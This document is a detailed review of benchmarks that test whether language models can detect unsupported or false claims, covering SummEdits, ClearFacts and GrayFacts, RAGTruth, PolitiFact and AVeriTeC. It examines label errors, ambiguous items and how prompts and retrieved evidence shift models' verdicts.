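Unclear cases may be more common in practice than in SummEdits, which starts from summaries that have passed a strict check. In DialSummEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, three people rated each summary's consistency from 1 to 5. GPT-4 called 2% of the lowest-rated summaries consistent, 88% of the highest-rated ones, and about half of the unclear ones, those with an average rating between 3 and 4. SummEdits can't show whether a model recognises that a case is unclear or just picks a verdict.

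A larger problem with planting errors is that they can be much easier to find than the errors models make on their own. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) tested a detector on both kinds. On HaluEval, where the errors are swapped names, the detector nearly always gave a hallucinated text a higher score than a faithful one. On RAGTruth, which contains real output from six models, it did so about 83% of the time.

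Real summaries also contain facts that are true but unsupported by the source. In one example from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, an article gives only the surnames of two footballers and the summary adds their first names. They found that models often miss such additions because the facts match what the models learned in training. Most edits in SummEdits change something the document states, and only 22% of its inconsistent summaries contain an added fact, so this weakness counts for less in the benchmark.

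GPT-3.5 wrote all the edits, because most other models tended to rewrite the whole summary. The benchmark therefore covers the kinds of errors one model produces when asked to make small changes. Many of the edits were easy to spot. The models' average balanced accuracy rose from 59.2% for summaries with one type of error to 74.1% for those with four.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that SummEdits can't show which models write the most accurate summaries. Vectara's leaderboard is better suited to that because it checks real summaries. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026, the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on the leaderboard. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, even though it has one of the two lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than any of these newer models,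 at 5.6%.

### Have later models closed the gap?

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest result on SummEdits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave verdicts on a sample of 146 summaries of chats and meetings. It accepted 91.1% of the consistent summaries and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 83.6%. In 2023, GPT-4 averaged 81.7% on the full chat and meeting sets, and the estimate for people was 90.1%.

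This suggests the gap had narrowed only slightly, but the sample is too small to be sure. Chance could move Sonnet 5.5's score by about 6 points in either direction, enough to put it below GPT-4 or close to the human estimate. Anthropic has stronger models than Sonnet 5.5, but the benchmark has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen some of its items in training.

Sonnet 5.5 still leaned towards "consistent", but Asgari and colleagues changed this with different instructions. They gave the model ten yes-or-no checks and failed any summary that did not pass all ten. The model then accepted only 76.7% of the consistent summaries and caught 83.6% of the inconsistent ones, and balanced accuracy fell to about 80%. A model's lean in a test like this therefore depends partly on the prompt and the scoring rule.

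Newer models have improved at detecting some of the naturally occurring errors in AggreFact. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 62.3 on AggreFact's summaries of CNN articles and GPT-5.2 scored 87.9. On the other half, very short summaries of BBC articles, GPT-4o scored 74.9 and GPT-5.2 scored 72.7. If the wrong labels are still in the benchmark, even a perfect checker would lose points on both halves.

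Progress also looks slower on the public leaderboard that includes AggreFact. In November 2026, the six systems with the highest overall averages had balanced accuracies of 63.9% to 67.8% on the CNN summaries. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which combines the verdicts of three models, reached 76.5%. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Si and colleagues, because the systems and prompts differ.

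### Can later models explain the errors they find?

*SummEdits* tests only verdicts. Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) built a harder successor, *SummExecEdit*, that also tests explanations. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus replace one short passage in each summary and explain the error this created. They then removed edits that were simple changes to dates or numbers, or simple reversals of meaning. The best accuracy on verdicts alone was about 74%.

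For each inconsistent summary, a model earns credit only if it flags the summary and explains the error. A partly correct explanation earns half credit. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Inconsistent summaries flagged | Explanation score when flagged | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 67% | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 0.31 | 0.27 |

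Llama 3.1 8B flagged the most inconsistent summaries of the three models, but its accuracy on the whole benchmark was only 54%, so it must have flagged most of the consistent ones too. Its poor explanations also show that it often failed to identify what was wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed more than half of the errors but usually explained the ones it caught correctly.

Claude 3 Opus had the highest joint score of the models tested, but it may have had an advantage because it had written some of the edits, along with the reference explanations used for grading.

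Thorat and colleagues also read 350 faulty explanations. Of these, 45.4% attributed the inconsistency to an unrelated part of the summary or document. Another 28.9% identified the real error but added something irrelevant, and 15.4% cited missing details, which do not make a summary inconsistent.

In 2025, Peisakhovsky and colleagues found the same confusion about missing details, even when the prompt told models to check only what the summary said. They asked four large models, including GPT-4o, to list every error in a summary. The best F1 score was 0.67.

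Models also detected errors more often than they located them in *C2-Faith* (2026), a benchmark that tests them on chains of reasoning instead of summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged 94.7% of the flawed chains but identified the exact faulty step in 55.8%. It also flagged 29.6% of the chains that had no planted error. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged 92.0% of the flawed chains and located the error in 68.0%. Both models date from 2025, so these results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 explain their verdicts.

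Training models to give better explanations requires a way to score them. Si and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter checker, FaithLens, partly by rewarding explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict. The weaker model saw the document, the claim and the explanation. This method rewards clear, persuasive explanations but doesn't guarantee they are true. It could also reward Alpaca's false statement about Mary Berry, since a weaker model that accepted the statement would still give the correct verdict, "inconsistent". Comparing each explanation with a description of the actual error, as Thorat and colleagues did, would catch this, but it requires a correct description for every item.

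## Wrong and ambiguous answers in fourteen benchmarks: ClearFacts and GrayFacts

Laban and colleagues found wrong labels in one benchmark by reading GPT-4's explanations for answers that differed from the labels. Seo and colleagues used a similar method on items from 14 benchmarks. They looked for label errors, where the official answer is wrong, and ambiguous items, on which careful readers can defend different answers. They corrected the label errors and kept those items in a cleaned benchmark called ClearFacts, and they put the ambiguous items in a separate set called GrayFacts.

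### From 14 benchmarks to 344 doubtful items

Eleven of the benchmarks came from a collection called LLM-AggreFact. The others were SciFact (claims about scientific research), Hover (claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex documents). Each item has a document, a claim and one of two labels, "attributable" (supported by the document) or "not attributable".

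Many statements make no sense on their own. For example, no one can check "This is not considered overpopulation" without knowing what "this" refers to. Seo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 405B to screen each statement without its document and removed those it did not classify as verifiable, about 42% of the examples. They removed another 3% because the statement nearly copied the document. The first filter affected some benchmarks much more than others. In samples of 100 statements, it rejected 85 from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, and only 6 from Reveal, which tests steps of reasoning.

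The researchers then sampled roughly equal numbers of items with each label, for a total of 1,749. They searched these for faults in three steps:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) gave a verdict on each item and explained it. At least one model contradicted the official label on about 40% of the items.
2. Three judges, all of them GPT-4o-mini with different prompts, screened the explanations. One checked that the explanation covered the whole statement, another that it led to the verdict, and the third that each step was sound. Only items that passed all three judges went forward, which left 344.
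3. Two of the paper's authors read each explanation. They recorded whether it was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

If both annotators found the explanation correct and nothing debatable, the item counted as a label error. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, the model had made the error. The rest counted as ambiguous. The two annotators' answers matched on only 52.4% of the items at first, so the researchers reviewed many of the disagreements again before settling on these figures:

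| Result | Items | Share of the 344 inspected | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

Among the disagreements that passed the judges, the model was clearly wrong in one out of five. An earlier study, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), also used models to find label errors, and estimated that 6% to 21% of labels in existing datasets were wrong.

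In nearly half of the 68 model errors, the model overlooked a detail. One statement calls a racing manager his father's "youngest son", and GPT-4o accepted it although the document doesn't mention the sons' birth order. Another statement correctly gives the difference between infection rates in a vaccine trial as 0.643, but GPT-4o miscounted the vaccine group as 13 people instead of 14 and so rejected the statement.

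### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous items by the main source of doubt:

| Kind | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document is about a photographer called Richardson, and the statement is about Terry Richardson. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A company says that its offensive tweet was a joke, and the statement says that it apologised. |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | A table of a language's sounds includes the phonetic symbol ɲ, and the statement says that the language has the Spanish ñ. |
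| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds, and the statement says "around 198". |
| Other | 2.5% | – |

An item can be ambiguous in more than one way. In one item from AggreFact's CNN articles, the verdict depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. A model treated the names as synonyms and called the statement attributable. Readers who know that the Red Devils are Manchester United would probably agree, but an annotator who didn't know the nickname might not. Seo and colleagues classed this as a gap in knowledge, but noted that the ambiguity is also contextual because the reader has to work out which club "United" means.

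Some of these items are much more debatable than others. Most people would agree, for example, that 197.9 is around 198. Under the sorting rule, one annotator's doubt could be enough to make an item ambiguous, so a less cautious pair of annotators might have classified some of the 159 ambiguous items as label errors or model errors.

### Which way the corrections ran

In the paper's table of labels, "not attributable" items fall from 869 to 693 and "attributable" items rise from 872 to 897. The two starting totals are slightly too low. The rows for the individual benchmarks add up to 873 and 876, which together make the full 1,749.

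These changes come from both correcting the label errors and removing the ambiguous items. The table doesn't separate the two effects, but other results in the paper do. Seo and colleagues report each model's macro F1 on GrayFacts, scored against the original labels, and the share of items it called attributable. The figures for MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are consistent only if 20 of the ambiguous items originally had the label "attributable" and 139 had "not attributable".

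The number of "attributable" items therefore rose by 21 even though 20 of them were removed, so relabelling must have added 41 more than it took away. Since 117 items were relabelled in all, 79 must have moved to "attributable" and 38 away from it.

| | "Attributable" | "Not attributable" |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 876 | 873 |
| Ambiguous items removed | −20 | −139 |
| Relabelled "attributable" | +79 | −79 |
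| Relabelled "not attributable" | −38 | +38 |
| After | 897 | 693 |

Most of the fall in "not attributable" items came from removing ambiguous ones. Relabelling alone would have lowered their share of the 1,749 items from 49.9% to 47.6%. What happens to the ambiguous items matters more. If all 159 counted as unsupported, the share would be 48.7%, and if all counted as supported, it would be 39.6%. The same statements can thus give an unsupported rate of 40% or 49% depending on how strictly annotators treat doubtful cases. (Neither figure estimates how often models make unsupported statements, because the researchers chose a sample with equal numbers of each label.)

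The corrections suggest that the original labels overstated how many statements were unsupported. However, the search was better at finding supported statements labeled "not attributable" than unsupported ones labeled "attributable". The prompt told the four models to accept a statement that the document strongly implied, so they were more likely to challenge "not attributable" labels. The earlier AggreFact audit looked only for unsupported statements that annotators had missed, so it could only find that the labels undercounted them.

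The number of hallucinations found in RAGTruth depends on how strict the annotation standard is. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original annotations with a stricter set. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators marked no hallucination while the new annotations mark at least one. In one of these, the original annotators missed a clear mistake. According to the source, an illness affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gives 100 passengers and 5 crew. The most common additions, however, are generalisations that go further than the source, and these are easier to dispute.

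Model judges can be stricter still. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested three of them on 176 answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as free of hallucinations. A Qwen model flagged hallucinations in 74.4% of the answers, a Llama model in 78.4% and a Gemma model in 97.7%. Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, so they may reflect real errors or false alarms.

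A strict standard causes the most trouble when researchers want to know whether an answer is true but check it only against a short reference answer. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 model answers to general-knowledge questions, of which 499 contained no false claim, and then had models label the same answers. When the prompt counted anything missing from the reference as a hallucination, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499. When the prompt counted only contradictions and false details, it flagged 76. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 and 54, respectively, so two strong models applied the first prompt very differently.

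### How the rankings changed

Seo and colleagues compared nine verifiers on the 1,749 original items and on the 1,590 in ClearFacts. One of them, MiniCheck, is a small specialised model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 35,000 examples of judging whether a text supports a statement. The others were general-purpose models that received instructions but no worked examples. These are the macro F1 scores for six of the nine, with ranks in brackets:

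| Verifier | Original items | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

Every score rose after the corrections, but MiniCheck's rose least, and it went from slightly ahead of o1 to 4.2 points behind. Its fall to fifth place is less certain, because it finished only half a point behind R1-Llama3.3, and chance alone can move a score on a test of this size by about two points in either direction.

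MiniCheck's published scores imply that it matched the original label on 60 of the 159 ambiguous items, while o1 matched it on only 15. Removing these items therefore raised o1's score much more than MiniCheck's.

GrayFacts scores are hard to interpret because of how the items were selected. Each was included because at least one of four models contradicted its label and gave an explanation that the judges accepted. Any model that reasons like those four will contradict many of the same labels and score badly. Tossing a coin would match about half the labels, far more than o1 did. Seo and colleagues found it unintuitive that Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than o1, and suggested that benchmarks differ in how they label ambiguous cases. That may be true, but selecting items this way would produce low scores even if every benchmark followed the same labeling rules.

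A comparison that doesn't use the labels gives better evidence that the GrayFacts items are ambiguous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the items in ClearFacts and 69.2% of the items in GrayFacts.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The models did better when the prompt included nine worked examples, three for each of the verdicts "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". (The scoring combined the last two.) Scores on ClearFacts rose for all but one of the 12 general-purpose models:

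| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 73.9 |

The choice of examples made little difference. With four other sets of nine, GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4.

The gain may not come from the examples alone, because the instructions changed too. The prompt without examples instructed the model to accept statements that the document strongly implies. The prompt with examples instructed it to answer "not attributable" if any information was missing. This seems to have made the models stricter, and the share of GrayFacts items that o1 labeled attributable fell from about 86% to 60%. Seo and colleagues did not test the new instructions without the examples.

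With the examples, o1 was 7.5 points ahead of MiniCheck. The gap was widest on CoverBench (75.1 against 59.3) and Hover (85.3 against 74.9), where the verifier has to combine several facts. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on artificial examples of this kind of reasoning, its overall score rose from 81.1 to 83.8. A small verifier costs much less to run, which matters when it scores a very large number of outputs during another model's training.

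### What the search could miss

Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used to search for faults from the ranking, changed a label only when two people agreed it was wrong, and warned that their 16% figure for faulty items does not apply to the full original benchmarks.

Models similar to the four excluded ones could still have an advantage. OpenAI made two of those four, as well as the judge model and o1, so the corrections might have favoured o1. The scores show little sign of this. Qwen2.5 32B, from a company whose models were not used in the search, gained 12.3 points, almost as much as o1's 12.7.

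A bias against MiniCheck is harder to rule out. If MiniCheck correctly rejected a wrong label that all four large models accepted, nobody inspected the item and MiniCheck was still marked wrong. *AtomCite* (2026), which tests whether cited pages support claims, describes an audit that addresses this problem. The annotators saw the claim and the page but no verdicts, and they also checked items that only rival verifiers had disputed. Of the labels disputed by the AtomCite verifier, 72.9% were wrong, compared with 2.3% of those that only its rivals had disputed. The original labels had also ranked a verifier that read only the page's extracted text above one that used the page image, and the audit reversed that order.

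People inspected only 344 of the 1,749 items. The other 1,405 kept their original labels without a human check, including about 350 that a model had disputed but the GPT-4o-mini judges had screened out. Seo and colleagues say they found few faults among the uninspected items in preliminary experiments.

The annotators also read a model's argument before deciding, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT. A persuasive but wrong explanation could have misled them. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, measured this risk with doctoral students who checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers. Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of these correctly. They then saw an AI agent's verdicts and arguments:

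| Before the students saw the agent's argument | Claims | Students' verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Student wrong, agent right | 40 | 32 corrected |
| Student right, agent wrong | 23 | 4 changed to the wrong verdict |
| Both wrong | 16 | None corrected |
| Both right | 64 | All still right |

Seeing the arguments helped far more often than it hurt, and after two more rounds with stronger agents the students judged 90.9% of the claims correctly. But they corrected none of the errors that they shared with the first agent. A search that starts from disagreements between models and labels likewise misses the errors that the two share.

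Two people can also agree on a wrong label. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators of long documents were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

### Later audits and scores

Audits from 2026 also attribute many apparent model errors to the benchmarks, but some of their estimates favor the models. Huang and colleagues used 188 SciFact claims to test a verifier that searches the scientific literature. Its verdicts differed from the labels on 29 claims. For 12 of these, the abstract supplied with the claim did not justify the label. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17, and agreed with the verifier on 4 of those 10.

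From these results, Huang and colleagues estimate that the verifier's real accuracy was 94.7% rather than 84.6%. This estimate assumes that the verifier was right in all 12 cases with unjustified labels and in about 40% of the cases the experts couldn't settle. But an abstract that fails to justify one verdict doesn't show that the opposite verdict is correct. The verifier's accuracy is 86.7% if the only corrections are the four cases the experts decided in its favour.

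Some of the disagreements arose because the verifier judged whether a claim was true, while the benchmark's label recorded only whether a given source supported it. One SciFact claim is that medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract paired with this claim supports it, as labeled. The verifier called the claim false because newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The label can be right about the abstract even if the claim no longer summarizes the research well.

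Usmanova and colleagues sampled 40 errors made by fact-checking systems on four benchmarks and had two Claude models review them. Both models attributed 38% of the errors to wrong or debatable labels. The researchers therefore treat differences between systems of less than about five points as possible label noise. No person checked the models' judgements, but the threshold fits the results from ClearFacts, where the largest lead that the corrections reversed was 3.7 points.

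Label errors matter more as scores approach 100%. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system for checking scientific claims that reached 96.2% accuracy on pairs of claims after its developers added GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They attribute most of the remaining errors to the benchmark. They also found that the labels could be inferred from the order of the released items, a fault that checking individual labels would not reveal.

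Scores on ClearFacts have changed little since 2025. *TriQua* (2026) tests newer open-weight models with worked examples in the prompt. Qwen3.5-122B scores 87.6 and the larger Qwen3.5-397B scores 86.2, both slightly below o1's 88.7. The prompts differ, and these are not the strongest models of 2026, so the scores don't establish that verifiers have stopped improving. Wrong labels among the 1,405 items that nobody inspected could also be lowering the scores.

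## Where the evidence comes from: PolitiFact and AVeriTeC

In ClearFacts, each claim comes with a document to judge it against. A person who asks a chatbot about a politician's statement usually supplies no document, so the chatbot has to rely on its training or search for evidence. Two studies from 2025 tested how much that evidence matters, and their results appear to conflict. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that giving models summaries of professional fact-checks more than tripled their scores on average. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) altered much of the evidence that a fact-checking system retrieved, but the total for each verdict barely changed.

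### PolitiFact's six verdicts

DeVerna and colleagues collected PolitiFact's fact-checks from 2007 to October 2024 and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 of the claims. Each model saw a claim and the name of whoever made it. It then chose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts or "not enough information". The prompt defined the verdicts roughly as follows:

| Verdict | Meaning | Claims |
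|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing | 639 |
| Mostly true | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information | 910 |
| Half true | Partly accurate, but leaves out important details or context | 907 |
| Mostly false | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts | 929 |
| False | Not accurate | 1,931 |
| Pants on fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous | 821 |

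PolitiFact rated as "pants on fire" a claim that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic". It never uses the verdict "not enough information", so a model that chose that verdict could not match the official answer.

### Memory, reasoning and web search

Nine of the 15 were standard models, with no search engine and no special training in reasoning. Answering from memory, they had macro F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32. Picking one of the six verdicts at random would score about 0.16, so the two smallest Llama models, at 0.14 and 0.15, did no better than chance. Always answering "false" would have been right for 31% of the claims, and only one of the nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was right at least that often (32%). PolitiFact's articles were public when developers trained these models, but the scores are so low that few of the models can have memorised many verdicts.

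Reasoning made little difference. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.38, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3-mini gained only 0.01 over GPT-4o, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 0.03. The average gain was therefore about 0.04. (The paper's figure of 0.06 leaves out the model that got worse.)

OpenAI's model scored higher with web search, but Google's did not. GPT-4o Search scored 0.76, nearly three times GPT-4o's score, although OpenAI released the two versions about four months apart and they may differ in other ways. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.27 with search and 0.32 without it. With search, it cited a web page in only 14 of 6,137 answers, which suggests it rarely found anything useful.

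In 46% of its replies, GPT-4o Search cited PolitiFact's own article about the claim it was checking. It matched PolitiFact's verdict on 77% of all claims, so even if every reply that cited the article was right, the replies that didn't cite it must have been right at least 57% of the time. That is about twice the 27% GPT-4o scored from memory. But some of those replies may have relied on the PolitiFact article without citing it, or on news reports that repeated its verdict.

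### Supplying the fact-checks

For the main experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote a one-paragraph summary of each of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. A search program then found the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim and added them to the prompt. These are some of the macro F1 scores:

| Model | Without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
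| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| o1 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

DeVerna and colleagues report an average increase of 233%, but this figure depends heavily on how low the initial scores were. The largest increase was 351%, for Llama 3.2 11B, whose score rose from 0.15 to 0.66. GPT-4o Search gained only 21% but had the highest final score.

They conclude that the models are limited by access to the right information rather than by their ability to reason about it. The experiment can't establish this, because the information included the answer, with PolitiFact's verdict stated in brackets after each summary. The search program put the matching summary among the first six for 98% of the claims. A program that identified that summary and copied its verdict would therefore have been right about 98% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4o.

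With the summaries, GPT-4o Search matched at least 93% of the official verdicts in every category except "pants on fire", where it matched 64%. These claims account for about 60% of its errors, and it probably labeled most of the ones it got wrong "false". The search program found the right summary less often for these claims, so the model did not always have the verdict to copy. When it did have the verdict, it may still have judged the claim false but not ridiculous.

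To separate reasoning from copying, the researchers would have had to supply the facts in each article without its conclusion. Deleting the verdict in brackets would not be enough, because they told GPT-3.5 to focus each summary on the article's main conclusion.

The summaries would still help with a rumour that fact-checkers have already examined, since a model that finds the earlier fact-check can report its verdict, but a new claim has no such article. When the search did not return the matching summary, the models often gave one of the six verdicts anyway instead of answering "not enough information".

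### How far the six verdicts can serve as truth

Models score lower on PolitiFact's six-point scale than when they choose only between true and false. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when given only those two options. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% for "true" claims to 47% for "mostly true" ones. The 70% is less impressive because PolitiFact checks more false claims than true ones. In DeVerna and colleagues' sample, always answering "false" would be right 60% of the time if "half true" counted as true.

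Some of the six verdicts also differ in ways that have little to do with accuracy. "False" and "pants on fire" both mean that a claim is inaccurate, but "pants on fire" also means that it is ridiculous. The line between "true" and "mostly true" depends on which omissions a journalist considers significant. A model that disagrees with PolitiFact on such a point hasn't necessarily got a fact wrong, but macro F1 treats the disagreement like any other error, so calling a "true" claim "mostly true" lowers the score as much as calling it "pants on fire".

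Results differ when the score reflects the order of the verdicts. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 estimated how misleading claims were instead of choosing a PolitiFact label. Its average scores rose from 0.37 for "true" claims to 0.55 for "mostly true", 0.77 for "mostly false" and 0.90 for "false". These averages are in the correct order, but they do not show how often the model was right about individual claims.

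The smaller GPT-5.4 mini also scored false claims as more misleading than true ones, with averages of 0.91 and 0.73. When the researchers converted its scores into true-or-false verdicts, its macro F1 was 0.70. Only 67 of the claims were "true", and the researchers chose the cut-off between true and false using the same data, so its F1 might be lower on new claims.

Other fact-checkers also combine different questions in one label. In *VeriTaS*, Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) found labels such as "legend" and "three Pinocchios" among the ratings of 104 organisations. They replaced such labels with separate scores for whether an image or video is authentic, whether the claim presents it in the right context, whether the claim is true, and whether it leaves out something important. A technically true claim that misleads by omission can then be scored as both true and incomplete,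 whereas PolitiFact has to choose a single point on its scale.

### The politics of the sources

DeVerna and colleagues also examined which websites the two GPT search models cited. The Gemini models cited too few to study. Without the summaries, 64% of GPT-4o Search's replies and 63% of GPT-4o mini Search's contained at least one link. The models cited fact-checking sites most often, followed by news outlets and government sites. PolitiFact was the most common single source.

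NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100 for reliability, rates nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The researchers also found that the sources leaned politically left, even with PolitiFact excluded.

To measure this, they used DomainDemo, a dataset that scores more than 129,000 websites by who shared links to them on Twitter between 2011 and 2022. Scores range from −1 for a site that only Democrats shared to +1 for one that only Republicans shared. PolitiFact scores about −0.3. The score describes a site's audience, so an accurate report that appeals mainly to Democrats counts as left-leaning regardless of its content.

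The left-leaning mix could come from the model, its search engine or the web itself. If left-leaning sites publish more about the claims that PolitiFact checks, even a neutral search would return more of those sites. Comparing the mix with an ordinary search engine's results for the same claims would help separate these explanations.

The leaning of the sources also doesn't establish that the verdicts lean the same way. To test that, researchers could compare the models' errors on Democrats' and Republicans' claims that received the same official verdict. They would need to check for lenient errors, such as rating one party's false claims "half true", as well as harsh ones. Even this comparison would miss any bias that the models share with PolitiFact, because the benchmark treats PolitiFact's verdicts as correct.

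A citation may not show where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), researchers changed a fact in every passage they gave a model, so any answer with the original fact had to come from memory. In 35 cases, Qwen2.5-7B gave the remembered fact and cited a passage that did not contain it. A program that checked whether the cited passage supported the answer could barely tell remembered answers from those based on the passages. Some of the links to PolitiFact may likewise accompany verdicts that the model reached without using the linked pages.

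### AVeriTeC and the HerO pipeline

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) makes it harder to look up the official verdict. It contains 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each fact-check into questions and answered them from web pages. They could not use the fact-checking article as evidence, and their search tool was meant to show only pages older than the claim. In the development set of 500 claims, about 6% of the answers still came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

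A second annotator, who saw only the questions and answers, then gave a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the researchers discarded the claim if the disagreement continued. The four verdicts are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last covers claims whose sources disagree and true claims that mislead by leaving out context. When a new team re-annotated 100 of the claims, the kappa for agreement on the verdicts was 0.62.

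Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *HerO at AVeriTeC*, built a system that came second in a competition on this dataset. HerO works in four steps:

1. A language model writes eight imaginary fact-checking passages about the claim.
2. A search program uses the claim and the passages as a query. It picks 10,000 sentences from a store of web pages by matching words, then selects the ten closest in meaning.
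3. A second model writes a question that each of the ten sentences answers.
4. A third model reads the claim with the ten questions and answers, and gives a justification and a verdict.

The imaginary passages may contain the words and names that a real article would use, which can help the search find that article, but they never serve as evidence themselves. The score for how closely the retrieved sentences matched the annotated answers rose modestly, from 0.26 with the claim alone to 0.28 with the passages.

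### Comparing the verdicts with the official ones

Bakke and Heggelund ran HerO with the small model Llama 3.1 8B in every step. They suspected that Llama's existing leaning on a claim would affect the imaginary passages it generated, then the search, and finally the verdict. They had Llama judge the 500 development claims without retrieved evidence, then compared its verdicts with the full system's.

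| Verdict | Official | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 122 | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 305 | 133 | 334 |
| Not enough evidence | 35 | 235 | 12 |
| Conflicting evidence | 38 | 33 | 12 |

Working from memory, Llama answered "not enough evidence" for 47% of the claims, which Bakke and Heggelund call a cautious bias. The annotators chose that verdict for 7%. But Llama, unlike the annotators, had no evidence to work from. A small model that doesn't recognise a claim should decline to judge it, and "not enough evidence" was the only one of the four options that let it do so.

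Retrieval produced the opposite error. The full system answered "not enough evidence" for 2.4% of the claims, about a third of the official share, and it also found conflicting evidence too rarely. It called 67% of the claims refuted, compared with 61% officially, because it underused those two labels rather than because it favoured "refuted" over "supported". Among the claims it labelled either supported or refuted, 70% were refuted, compared with 71% officially. That share was 57% when Llama answered from memory, so without evidence it was, if anything, reluctant to refute claims.

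Matching totals do not prove that the verdicts were right, because a system could refute 305 claims and choose the wrong ones. The table can show that a system uses a verdict too often, but measuring its accuracy requires comparing its verdicts with the official answers claim by claim.

Bakke and Heggelund compared Llama's verdicts from memory with the full system's, claim by claim, and found that they agreed on only 31% of the claims. The full system refuted 81% of the claims that Llama refuted from memory, but it refuted 67% of all claims, so much of this agreement could be coincidence. It supported only 38 of the 99 claims that Llama supported from memory.

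### Prompts for and against a claim

In the second experiment, Bakke and Heggelund changed the prompt for the imaginary passages. They told Llama to support the claim in one version, refute it in another, and give a balanced view in a third. The later steps stayed the same.

One claim was that Sean Connery wrote a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting prompt led the model to write a passage about a 2008 biography in which Apple had approached Connery, while the refuting prompt led it to write one that called his refusal a popular myth.

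The prompts affected which documents the search found. Of all the documents found with either the supporting or the refuting prompt, 42% were found with both. Bakke and Heggelund describe about half of the documents as unique to each prompt, but this overstates the change. If two lists of ten documents have six in common, they contain 14 different documents, so the overlap is 6/14, or 43%, but only four of the ten documents in each list are unique to it.

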